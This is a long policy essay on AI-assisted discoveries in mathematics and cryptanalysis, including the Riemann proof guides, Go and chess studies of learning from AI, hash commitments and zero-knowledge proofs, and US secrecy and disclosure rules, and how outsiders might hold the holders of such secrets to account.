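Several mathematicians have tried to explain the Riemann proof. By November 22 Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three companies' AI systems. It deduces the hypothesis mainly from one inequality about prime numbers and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the proof into fourteen components and also locates the difficulty in a single estimate about primes. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), published on December 2, gives a shorter route but does not derive the key arithmetic bound. So after twelve days these writers could explain how the hypothesis follows from the hard estimate, but none had given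 a complete human-readable proof of the estimate. Other mathematicians were interested too. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture on the proof on December 1.

Some AI proofs are hard to read only because nobody has written them well. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quoted a commentator who said that most of the papers were hard even for experts to read, but that someone had asked Claude to rewrite one and got a better version. An August paper about the zeros of the zeta function, which names Claude (2026) as its author, is only about 34 pages. Two mathematicians studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

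### When checking is the hard part

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid even if it proves the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof checker Lean, warns readers to run certain tests before trusting AI-written code. About 45 percent of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code, but nobody had yet run these tests on it systematically. OpenAI's authors have retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

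Matthew Green drew a related distinction between the two attacks that Anthropic published in July. Anyone can test the attack on HAWK by running it, which takes a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. The attack on shortened AES needs about 2^89 operations, which is more than anyone can carry out, so it exists only as an analysis on paper. Green was not sure how much of the claimed speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail. A Lean proof might help, but an expert would still have to confirm that the theorem describes the attack correctly.

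How easily a discovery can be checked affects what a thief gains by stealing it. Someone who steals a working attack can try it and confirm the same day that it works, but someone who steals notes about a subtle speed-up has to repeat the checking, much as Soviet physicists rechecked the reports from Los Alamos.

### What Go players learned from machines

The best evidence on whether experts can learn from a superhuman machine comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. DeepMind later published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, then retired the program without releasing it. Players could study AlphaGo's published moves but could not query it about other positions. In October 2017 volunteers released Leela Zero, an open program that followed the design in DeepMind's papers. Anyone could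 enter a position and see the program's candidate moves, its predicted continuation of the game, and how each move changed its estimated chance of winning.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used this sequence of events to compare the two kinds of access. The study examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, it used Leela Zero to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if they had played the program's choice. The average loss was about 3.5 percentage points a move. In the first 50 moves of a game, this loss barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but dropped clearly after the open programs appeared.

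South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little time or computing power to study with AI, so they provided a comparison group. After the open programs came out, the loss per move fell by 0.28 points more among other players than among those in the army. When only AlphaGo's moves were available, the difference was 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. Players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's moves were available, did not fall significantly behind, so army life alone probably doesn't explain the result.

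The study is weaker evidence that AlphaGo's moves taught players nothing. The margin of error around the 0.08 is wide enough to include an improvement as large as the later one. Players also had only 19 months with AlphaGo's games and may have needed longer to learn from them. Leela Zero let players try any alternative and see what happened, as often as they liked, but it didn't explain its choices in words.

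*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period, with 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The researchers used KataGo, another open program, to rate the moves. Move quality hardly improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody had played before. The table shows average move quality in percentage points of winning chance, measured against other moves in the earlier period.

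| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AI, leaving the known path usually cost a player something. Afterwards it cost almost nothing, and players did it earlier in the game.

Professional Go players seem to have learned something general enough to use in positions they had never studied, rather than just memorising the machine's answers. About 60 percent of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence of moves not previously recorded.

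In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Modern players keep more of these areas unsettled at once, much as the programs do. But AlphaGo can't be the only cause, because the rise began after 2008, when Go programs were still far weaker than professionals. It peaked in 2016–19. Players also still make more mistakes when there are more fights at once, while the engines seem to make few however many there are. Cerioli and colleagues mention other research that found players converging on fewer patterns, so learning from the same few machines may have narrowed the game in some ways.

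Go is an easy case for learning because the program can estimate within seconds how much each move changes a player's chance of winning. No program can give a mathematician such a precise estimate for a step in a proof. The Go studies are still relevant to the proposal that labs keep their best models internal and give scientists access only through products. Scientists might learn a good deal from a model if they can question it freely. If they receive only finished answers, they are closer to the position of Go players in 2016, who could see AlphaGo's moves but could not query the program.

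### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A model may also contain knowledge that nobody has asked it to write down. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these lists for patterns associated with particular plans, then discarded most of them. They kept only patterns that were teachable and contained information missing from the lists that human games produced. To test whether a pattern was teachable, they checked whether another AI program could learn it from examples.

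The researchers turned the remaining patterns into chess puzzles for four of the world's best grandmasters. After trying some puzzles and seeing what AlphaZero would have done, the players were better at finding its moves in further puzzles. In one position, most strong players would capture a pawn with the rook and keep attacking near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage.

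The study had four players and no separate comparison group, so practice could account for some of the gain. It also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are able to learn, because the researchers had removed whatever seemed unteachable. But it does show that people could learn some of that knowledge and that they had not picked it up from years of watching the program's games.

Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, and their method required access to AlphaZero's internal numbers, so outsiders who had only the games could not have repeated it. But AlphaZero's ability did not stay exclusive to DeepMind, even though the model was private. DeepMind had published how AlphaZero worked, and volunteers used the description to build an open version, Lc0, which was still among the strongest chess programs in 2023.

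### Announcing a result without its method

People who hear only that a result exists learn less than those volunteers did, but it may be enough to make them start looking. Suppose an intelligence agency would have to spend $5 million to search for an attack worth $50 million. The search makes sense only if the chance of success is above 10 percent, so the agency won't bother if it thinks the chance is 2 percent. If a rival's announcement raises its estimate to 40 percent, the search has an expected value of $20 million, four times its cost, even though the agency still has no idea how the attack works.

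An announcement can also reduce the work of searching. OpenAI paid for agents on both sides of the Navier–Stokes problem, which a lab that already knew the answer would not have needed to do. Mathematicians who know that the Jacobian conjecture fails in three dimensions can likewise stop trying to prove it there, though this failure doesn't settle the two-dimensional case, which was still open when Tao wrote.

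How much the answer alone reveals depends on the discovery. The Jacobian formula revealed nearly everything because people could analyze it. A decrypted message would show that an attack exists but almost nothing about how to repeat it.

### Secrets that their holders do not understand

A lab, or anyone who steals its program, can use an attack on encryption without understanding it, just as a programmer can use Miller's primality test. Scientists who want to design a better encryption scheme need to know why the attack works. Publishing working code without an explanation would therefore give attackers nearly everything they want, but designers much less.

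The lab also needs some understanding of a discovery to keep it secret well. It has to know which part of a result is dangerous before it can publish the harmless part, and how far the idea extends before it can promise that other systems are safe. There is no public evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI fail to understand the weaknesses they found in encryption, but they may not understand every future discovery.

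A lab that doesn't understand its own discovery can also overestimate how long it will stay secret. Someone who saw the first version of the Riemann proof might have guessed that a rival would need to reproduce 17 million lines, but five days later 76,000 lines were enough. If a lab's first version of a secret is long and clumsy, there may be a much shorter route that the lab hasn't noticed, and a rival may find it first.

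### Losing a discovery along with the model

A model doesn't automatically retain what it finds. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), John D. Cook recounts asking Claude, just after the announcement about the Jacobian conjecture, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude answered that there was no counterexample and that the problem was still open. The counterexample was in the record of the conversation that produced it and in the memories of people who had read it, but finding it had not changed the model.

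A lab that keeps good records can retire a model and still have the theorems it found. If the lab deletes the records for security, it must be able to run the search again to recover them. A later, better model could probably repeat most discoveries, but the lab might have to wait for one, especially if the government had made it withdraw the original model. Knowledge like what AlphaZero learned about evaluating chess positions is easier to lose, because it exists only inside the model until someone extracts it.

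The American nuclear weapons programme lost the knowledge of how to make one of its own materials, without any AI being involved. In the 1980s a plant in Tennessee made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for the warheads of submarine missiles. When the government wanted more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. Relearning it took years. Even after engineers had rebuilt the old process, some batches came out wrong because the original material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. Modern cleaning removed the impurity, and the people who first made Fogbank had not known it was important.

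## Can the holder of a secret be held to account without publishing it?

Outsiders have to trust Anthropic and OpenAI when they say they reported the encryption weaknesses promptly and are guarding them carefully. Without the exact discovery dates, outsiders can't check even how promptly the companies reported them. Full publication would settle such questions but give away the attack. There are ways to check on the holder of a secret without publishing it, the oldest of which is a kind of word puzzle.

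### Sealed claims

In the summer of 1610 Galileo looked at Saturn through his telescope and saw what he took for three bodies. He wanted to keep observing without losing the credit if somebody else saw the same thing, so he sent a string of 37 jumbled letters to Prague, where Johannes Kepler tried to solve it. In November Galileo revealed the answer, a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*, in 1676 and gave the solution two years later, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force").

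Anagrams don't hide a claim well. Hooke's 14 letters have 14!/(3! × 3! × 2!), or about 1.2 billion, arrangements, which a computer can run through in minutes. Anagrams also don't commit the author to one claim. Kepler rearranged all 37 of Galileo's letters into a clumsy Latin line saying that Mars had two moons. Mars does have two moons, though nobody saw them until 1877. If someone had found them in 1611, Galileo could have falsely said that he had meant them. A sealed claim can show when somebody made it, but not that it is true. Galileo's anagram was actually about Saturn, and it was wrong because he had seen the planet's rings and mistaken them for something else.

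A hash commitment solves the first two problems. Suppose a lab wants to record today whether it can break a certain cipher. If it published the hash of the word "yes", anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched, which is roughly how the title of Anthropic's lattice paper leaked. So the lab adds 128 random binary digits to the word and publishes the hash of the whole text. Someone who guesses the word still has 2^128 possible endings to try, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second. When the lab later publishes the word and the digits, anyone can recompute the hash. If the hash function is sound, the lab can't switch to "no", because nobody knows how to find a second text with the same hash.

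A lab could make a cryptographic commitment to a dated description of each dangerous discovery on the day it made the discovery. Years later, when the attack described no longer mattered, the lab could open the commitment and show how long it had waited before warning anyone. But it could also commit to contradictory statements and open whichever suited it, or never open an embarrassing one. To prevent this, somebody would have to keep a numbered public list of the commitments and make the lab eventually open every one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it made such commitments.

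### Proving it without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof can convince people that someone knows a secret while it is still secret. A small example uses the same arithmetic that Alice and Bob used to agree on a key. Alice has a secret number, 6. She has published 9, the remainder when 2^6 is divided by 11, and wants to convince Bob that she knows the secret number.

Alice picks a random number, say 8, and sends Bob the remainder of 2^8, which is 3. Bob tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she must tell him the random number, and he checks that 2^8 leaves 3. If it lands tails, she must tell him the sum of the random number and the secret. That is 14, which she reduces to 4 because the remainders repeat every ten powers. Bob checks that 2^4 and 3 × 9 leave the same remainder, which is 5.

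An impostor can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, so Bob catches her half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a new random number, her chance of fooling him is less than one in a million. Bob learns nothing about the secret itself, because in each round he sees either a random number or the secret disguised by one. (With numbers this small he could find the secret by trial. Real systems use enormous ones.)

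A lab whose attack on elliptic curves takes little computation could give an even simpler demonstration. An outsider would create a new public key, and the lab would send back the matching private key. If the attack takes too much computation to run, the lab could instead prove that it has a valid mathematical argument that the attack works. In 2024 three Stanford cryptographers published zkPi, a method for proving in zero knowledge that one holds a Lean proof of a given theorem. But the theorem has to be public. Operators who read that P-256 can be broken in fewer than 2^100 steps would know how urgently to move, but every codebreaking agency would also know what to look for.

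### Google's hidden circuit

In the spring of 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support its claim about a real attack without publishing the details. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could break the elliptic curve behind Bitcoin in minutes. That is nearly 20 times fewer qubits than in earlier estimates. The group had always published its methods, but now thought it prudent to withhold details of better quantum attacks. It still wanted people to believe the estimate, because owners who think an attack is far off may delay replacing their encryption. An estimate without evidence could also look like an attempt to frighten cryptocurrency holders.

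The secret was a circuit, a list of operations for adding two points on the curve, which is the part of the attack that needs the most computation. Google published a hash of the circuit, which committed it to that circuit. A program then used the circuit to generate about 9,000 random-looking test inputs, so that Google could not pick inputs that happened to work. The program ran the circuit on them, checked the answers and counted the operations. The zero-knowledge proof showed that the program had done all this with the hashed circuit, and that the circuit was no larger than Google said. It did not show that the circuit was right for every possible input, but the attack doesn't require that. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof revealed two unsurprising features of their design.

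Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that it had a better circuit than Google's, though it had no such circuit. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes two mistakes in Google's checking program. One allowed operations to bypass the counter, so a circuit with almost six million of the most demanding operations appeared to have none. The other allowed the circuit to erase information in a way that no quantum computer could. Google repaired the program, and the mistakes didn't affect its own estimate. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in compilers, proof systems and the people who write them instead of in scientific experts. The company could find the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program, which is a good reason always to publish that part.

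On June 1, about two months after Google's announcement, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) made a comparable circuit public. It needs about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 percent fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, later explained that the main technique had been visible in a paper his team published in October 2025. The short delay probably did little harm or good, since nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run either circuit. The proof was more useful than the delay because it made the estimate credible immediately.

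According to SecurityWeek, Google developed this approach with the US government and proposed it as a model for others. The December warnings about elliptic curves included no such proof, and outsiders spent days guessing what the labs had found.

Even a perfect proof would have left many of their questions open. Google proved that it had a circuit, but not who else had seen it or what anyone had done with it. A lab would also find it hard to prove that it has no other secrets, because that claim covers everything on its computers and in its employees' heads.

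### Deadlines when there is no patch

Coordinated disclosure sets a deadline for the holder of a secret. The finder of a software flaw tells its maker privately and publishes the flaw after a fixed time, traditionally 90 days, whether or not the maker has repaired it. Without a deadline, companies often left flaws unrepaired for months or years, because customers didn't know about them and couldn't complain. Trail of Bits calls it good practice to wait another 30 days after a repair before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it.

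In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel and other chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let one program read another's data. The companies agreed to stay silent until January 9, 2018. Outsiders noticed strange changes to the Linux operating system, worked out roughly what they were for, and forced an announcement six days early. By then, many competing companies had kept the secret for seven months.

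A mathematical weakness in encryption is even harder to fix, because no single company makes elliptic curves and nobody can patch them. They protect software updates, passports, messaging apps and bank cards, and the owner of each system has to replace them separately. Babbush and colleagues justified withholding their circuit by relying on the usual exception for repairs that require a change to a technical standard.

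The exception could last forever, because a lab that waited until everything was safe before publishing an attack on elliptic curves would never publish. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are held in an old format that exposes their public keys, and the total number of dormant coins at risk may reach 2.3 million. Those coins were worth between $73 billion and $99 billion at the December 5 price. Many of the owners have lost their private keys, so they can't move the coins to a safer scheme.

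A deadline could still work if it allowed extensions. The lab might set a date, such as 2028, and have to justify each further year of secrecy to an outside panel. Its case would weaken as banks, browsers and governments finished migrating. Defenders would eventually get the details, which Trail of Bits thinks zero-knowledge proofs cannot replace.

### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

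The US government also finds security flaws, and its intelligence agencies often want to keep them secret. Since about 2010 it has decided such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published the rules in 2017. An agency that learns of an unpublished flaw submits it to a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies, including the NSA, the CIA, Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board tries to agree on whether to tell the maker, and votes if it can't. Each year it reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

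The officials consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether the maker can repair it. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying, military operations and criminal investigations. They also consider the harm to American companies and to relations with other countries if the secret came out.

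The best-known example used to argue against the process is EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years before learning that someone had stolen it. The agency then warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May criminals or spies used it to spread WannaCry, which locked more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals. The officials who had kept the flaw secret could defend each year's decision by pointing to the intelligence it produced, but they seem to have given too little weight to the risk of theft.

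Critics also object that the NSA runs the board's secretariat, that no law requires the process, and that it has large exceptions. In 2016 the FBI paid a company to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone but did not buy the details of the method, so it had nothing to submit. According to the first public count, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had kept in earlier years. The count did not include the number of flaws the government was still keeping, which an outsider would most want to know.

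The criteria suit AI discoveries fairly well. If rediscovery now takes weeks or months, officials should keep fewer flaws than they did in 2017. The procedure fits less well, since it assumes a product with a maker to inform. Nobody has said publicly whether the elliptic-curve weakness went before the board. The process also covers only what the government holds, so a lab that finds a flaw and tells nobody doesn't have to submit it.

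### Secret patents

The US government has also tried to control discoveries made by private people. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the wartime system of patent secrecy orders permanent. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that Patent Office staff compare each application with a list of sensitive subjects and send any that seem sensitive to a defence agency, which decides whether publication would harm national security. An order binds everyone who knows of the invention, and the inventor can lose the patent if the order is disobeyed.

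Inventors can't easily avoid what is on the list, because it is classified. The government has released a 1971 edition, which includes solar generators and inflatable boats. An inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce but may not know what the objection was. The law also promises compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) found this right "more illusory than real".

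The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's recent figures.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

Congress meant yearly renewal to keep secrecy orders from lasting too long, but agencies evidently renew almost all of them. In 2024 they lifted 40 of about 6,200 orders. At that rate, about half would still be in force after a century. A scheme in which labs or officials review their own secrets every year would likewise do little if renewing secrecy is easier than explaining why a secret can now come out.

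The NSA asked for two of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024 and for none in the four years before. It was more active in cryptography in 1978, when the government imposed orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a telephone scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. According to a declassified NSA history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security" with the scrambler. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months.

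In January 1987 the US Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on a zero-knowledge proof scheme by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir that lets people prove who they are without revealing a password. All three worked in Israel and had already described the scheme to audiences in several countries. The office withdrew the order within days.

### Born secret

American law treats nuclear weapons more strictly. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. People call such information "born secret".

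In 1979 the government used this rule to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified papers. He had read encyclopedias and public reports, toured weapons plants and asked questions. Judge Robert Warren forbade publication in March. He recognised that this seriously limited free speech, but thought that wrongly allowing publication might help to cause a nuclear war.

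The ban lasted about six months. Other people began looking for the same secret, and one of them found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, that explained much of what Morland had written. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

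The government revealed that Morland was close to the truth by going to court. It would face the same problem if it tried to stop a lab from publishing an attack on encryption, and its legal case would be weaker because Congress has never passed a born-secret rule for mathematics.

### Inman and the cryptographers

In the 1970s, academic cryptographers over whom the NSA had little legal power began to make discoveries of interest to it. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that a planned conference talk by Martin Hellman's group at Stanford might break export law. Hellman had earlier tried to stay out of the agency's way, but according to Stanford Magazine, NSA staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid, presumably because the list would have revealed what the agency knew. Stanford's lawyer advised that publishing was legal, and Hellman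 gave the talk.

In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation about research proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the NSA thought that publishing the likely results openly would damage national security, and suggested that the two men ask the agency for support instead. The NSA also wanted a law to restrict cryptography papers, but could not get one. In 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, warned scientists that the government might impose restrictions if they did not restrain themselves.

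In 1981, a study group of academics, officials and people from industry agreed on a voluntary scheme under which authors could send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Inman later praised the scheme to Congress as exemplary, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged that the scheme had failed.

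The scheme didn't stop the growth of public cryptography, but it gave the NSA a chance to explain a danger to an author who hadn't noticed it, much as Breit's committee did for physicists in 1940. Its weakness was that an author could learn what the agency feared only by trusting an agency that wouldn't explain itself.

In 1985 President Reagan signed NSDD-189, a directive that set the policy on secrecy for most university research. It said that the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that if security required control, the government should classify the work. The directive followed the advice of the National Academies. According to their *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), their 1982 review had found that "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and so weaken the country.

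NSDD-189 offers frontier labs little protection. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and sets it apart from companies' proprietary research. A lab that keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons can't easily claim the freedom that the directive gives to people who publish.

### The export controls of the 1990s

The government's last big attempt to restrict cryptography applied to products instead of papers. The government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and for years generally let companies export only versions with keys of 40 binary digits, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found such a key in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers.

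Encryption also got past the export controls in other ways. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread over the internet in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without charging him. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally take abroad and scan. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that source code is speech, although it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000.

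Some of the harm lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them. The export policy had done little to stop foreigners from getting strong encryption, but it had left Americans with weak encryption they didn't know they had.

### Judging the NSA's plans

The NSA's 2026 draft rules, which include clearances, a first look at findings and limits on what customers can do, look in some ways more enforceable than these earlier efforts. Inman had to persuade hundreds of professors, while the NSA now has to deal with a handful of companies. Nobody could control a program like PGP once people had copied it, but a lab can stop a model on its own servers from helping with codebreaking. The rules do share a defect with the export controls, because they would not cover models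 that people download or, as Soghoian objected, foreign labs.

The legal basis is less clear. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A theorem proved by a private company's model normally falls outside it. The government could get around this with contracts, by paying for some of the research or by making a clearance a condition of access to its own secrets. If it instead ordered a lab not to publish, a judge would probably treat the order as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow these, and Nestor doubts that even patent secrecy orders would survive a proper challenge.

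But few inventors have ever brought one, and a lab may not either, because it needs the government's goodwill for contracts, export licences and, if VandeHei is right, permission to release its models. If a company gives in to an informal request, a judge has nothing to review. For the public, a formal rule might be better than the present arrangement simply because people could read and contest it.

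*NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) points out that the NSA has always had a conflict of interest, because its job is both to intercept communications and to protect them. It has sometimes put protection first, as when it helped to strengthen DES against an attack that outsiders had not found. But it also designed Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that became a federal standard in 2006. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have built in a way to predict the numbers, and so break encryption that relied on them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done this, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. A panel advising President Obama had recommended moving the protective work to a separate agency, but in 2016 the NSA merged the two sides more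 closely.

If the NSA had the right to see every finding first, it could read other people's messages for a time while everyone else still trusted the encryption. There is some evidence that it would not abuse this right. VandeHei reports that the agency issued its December warning sooner than even the companies had expected. He also thinks it is the only federal agency with the skills to test the best models, so excluding it would be unwise.

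A better rule would send each finding to the NSA and, at the same time, to an agency that only protects systems, such as CISA, or to NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. According to Geo News, that department has traditionally guarded against the spread of American cryptography. Either agency could then object if the NSA wanted to delay disclosure. A few more people would know the secret, but someone would have to justify not disclosing it.

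### Laws about models

Newer laws make AI companies report on their models, including some they use only internally. California's SB 53, the law that protects some lab employees who give warnings, also requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation.

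A secret discovery would probably not have to appear in these reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, in one of a few listed ways. One of these is a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If employees direct a model to look for weaknesses in encryption and then keep its findings secret, that doesn't clearly fit anything on the list. The company might have to disclose that its model is good at codebreaking, but not that the model has broken a code.

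The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar gap. Companies that sign it promise to assess their most advanced models for four main risks, including help with cyberattacks, to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and to report serious incidents. But the code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties mostly concern models put on the European market. It may not cover a model that a lab keeps for its own use in California, or the discoveries made with that model.

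Most other arrangements are voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn such practices into law. These frameworks too mainly cover what a model might do, and include little about what its owner should do with a result.

Lawmakers could extend the reporting duties to discoveries. The simplest version would require labs to report confidentially, within a fixed time, any finding that defeats widely used security. It would have to exclude ordinary software flaws, which labs now find by the hundred and already report to the software's makers. A duty to report all valuable discoveries would be much harder to justify, because it would cover the trade secrets of every company that uses AI for research. It would also create a central store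 of secrets for spies to steal.

### Showing a secret to a few people

An outsider who suspects that a secret has harmed them can go to court, where a judge can order a company to show evidence to the other side under a promise of confidentiality. Such orders can be hard to get. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) looked at 24 American cases in which someone asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. The courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

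Cen and colleagues point out that a court wants to know why a program's source code matters when someone asks to see it, but the flaw that would make it matter may be visible only in the code. In a New Jersey case, one of the exceptions, the defendant could point to a rival program whose code another judge had already opened to review. Experts had found that the rival program left out some of the weaker DNA evidence, which could make a suspect look guiltier. This could not be learned from the program's published description.

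The holder of a secret can give outsiders much of what they need without revealing everything. Cen and colleagues suggest that when a company won't reveal a model's inner workings, a court could accept a substitute, such as letting an expert query the model and read its logs. If the secret is a cryptographic attack, a neutral cryptographer could inspect it on the lab's premises and tell the court only how much computing it needs and when the lab found it. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it showed its lattice papers to outside reviewers, though it planned to publish those papers anyway.

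Inspection works best if somebody can start it without already knowing the secret. A court has to wait for someone to sue, and a farmer who sold his land cheaply will not sue over the copper beneath it while he knows nothing about it. A standing inspector could have the right to ask a lab what it is withholding, without waiting for a complaint, and a duty to publish at least the number of secrets and their age. The inspector would still depend on the lab to answer truthfully, so the law would need heavy penalties for lying and protection for employees who report a false answer.
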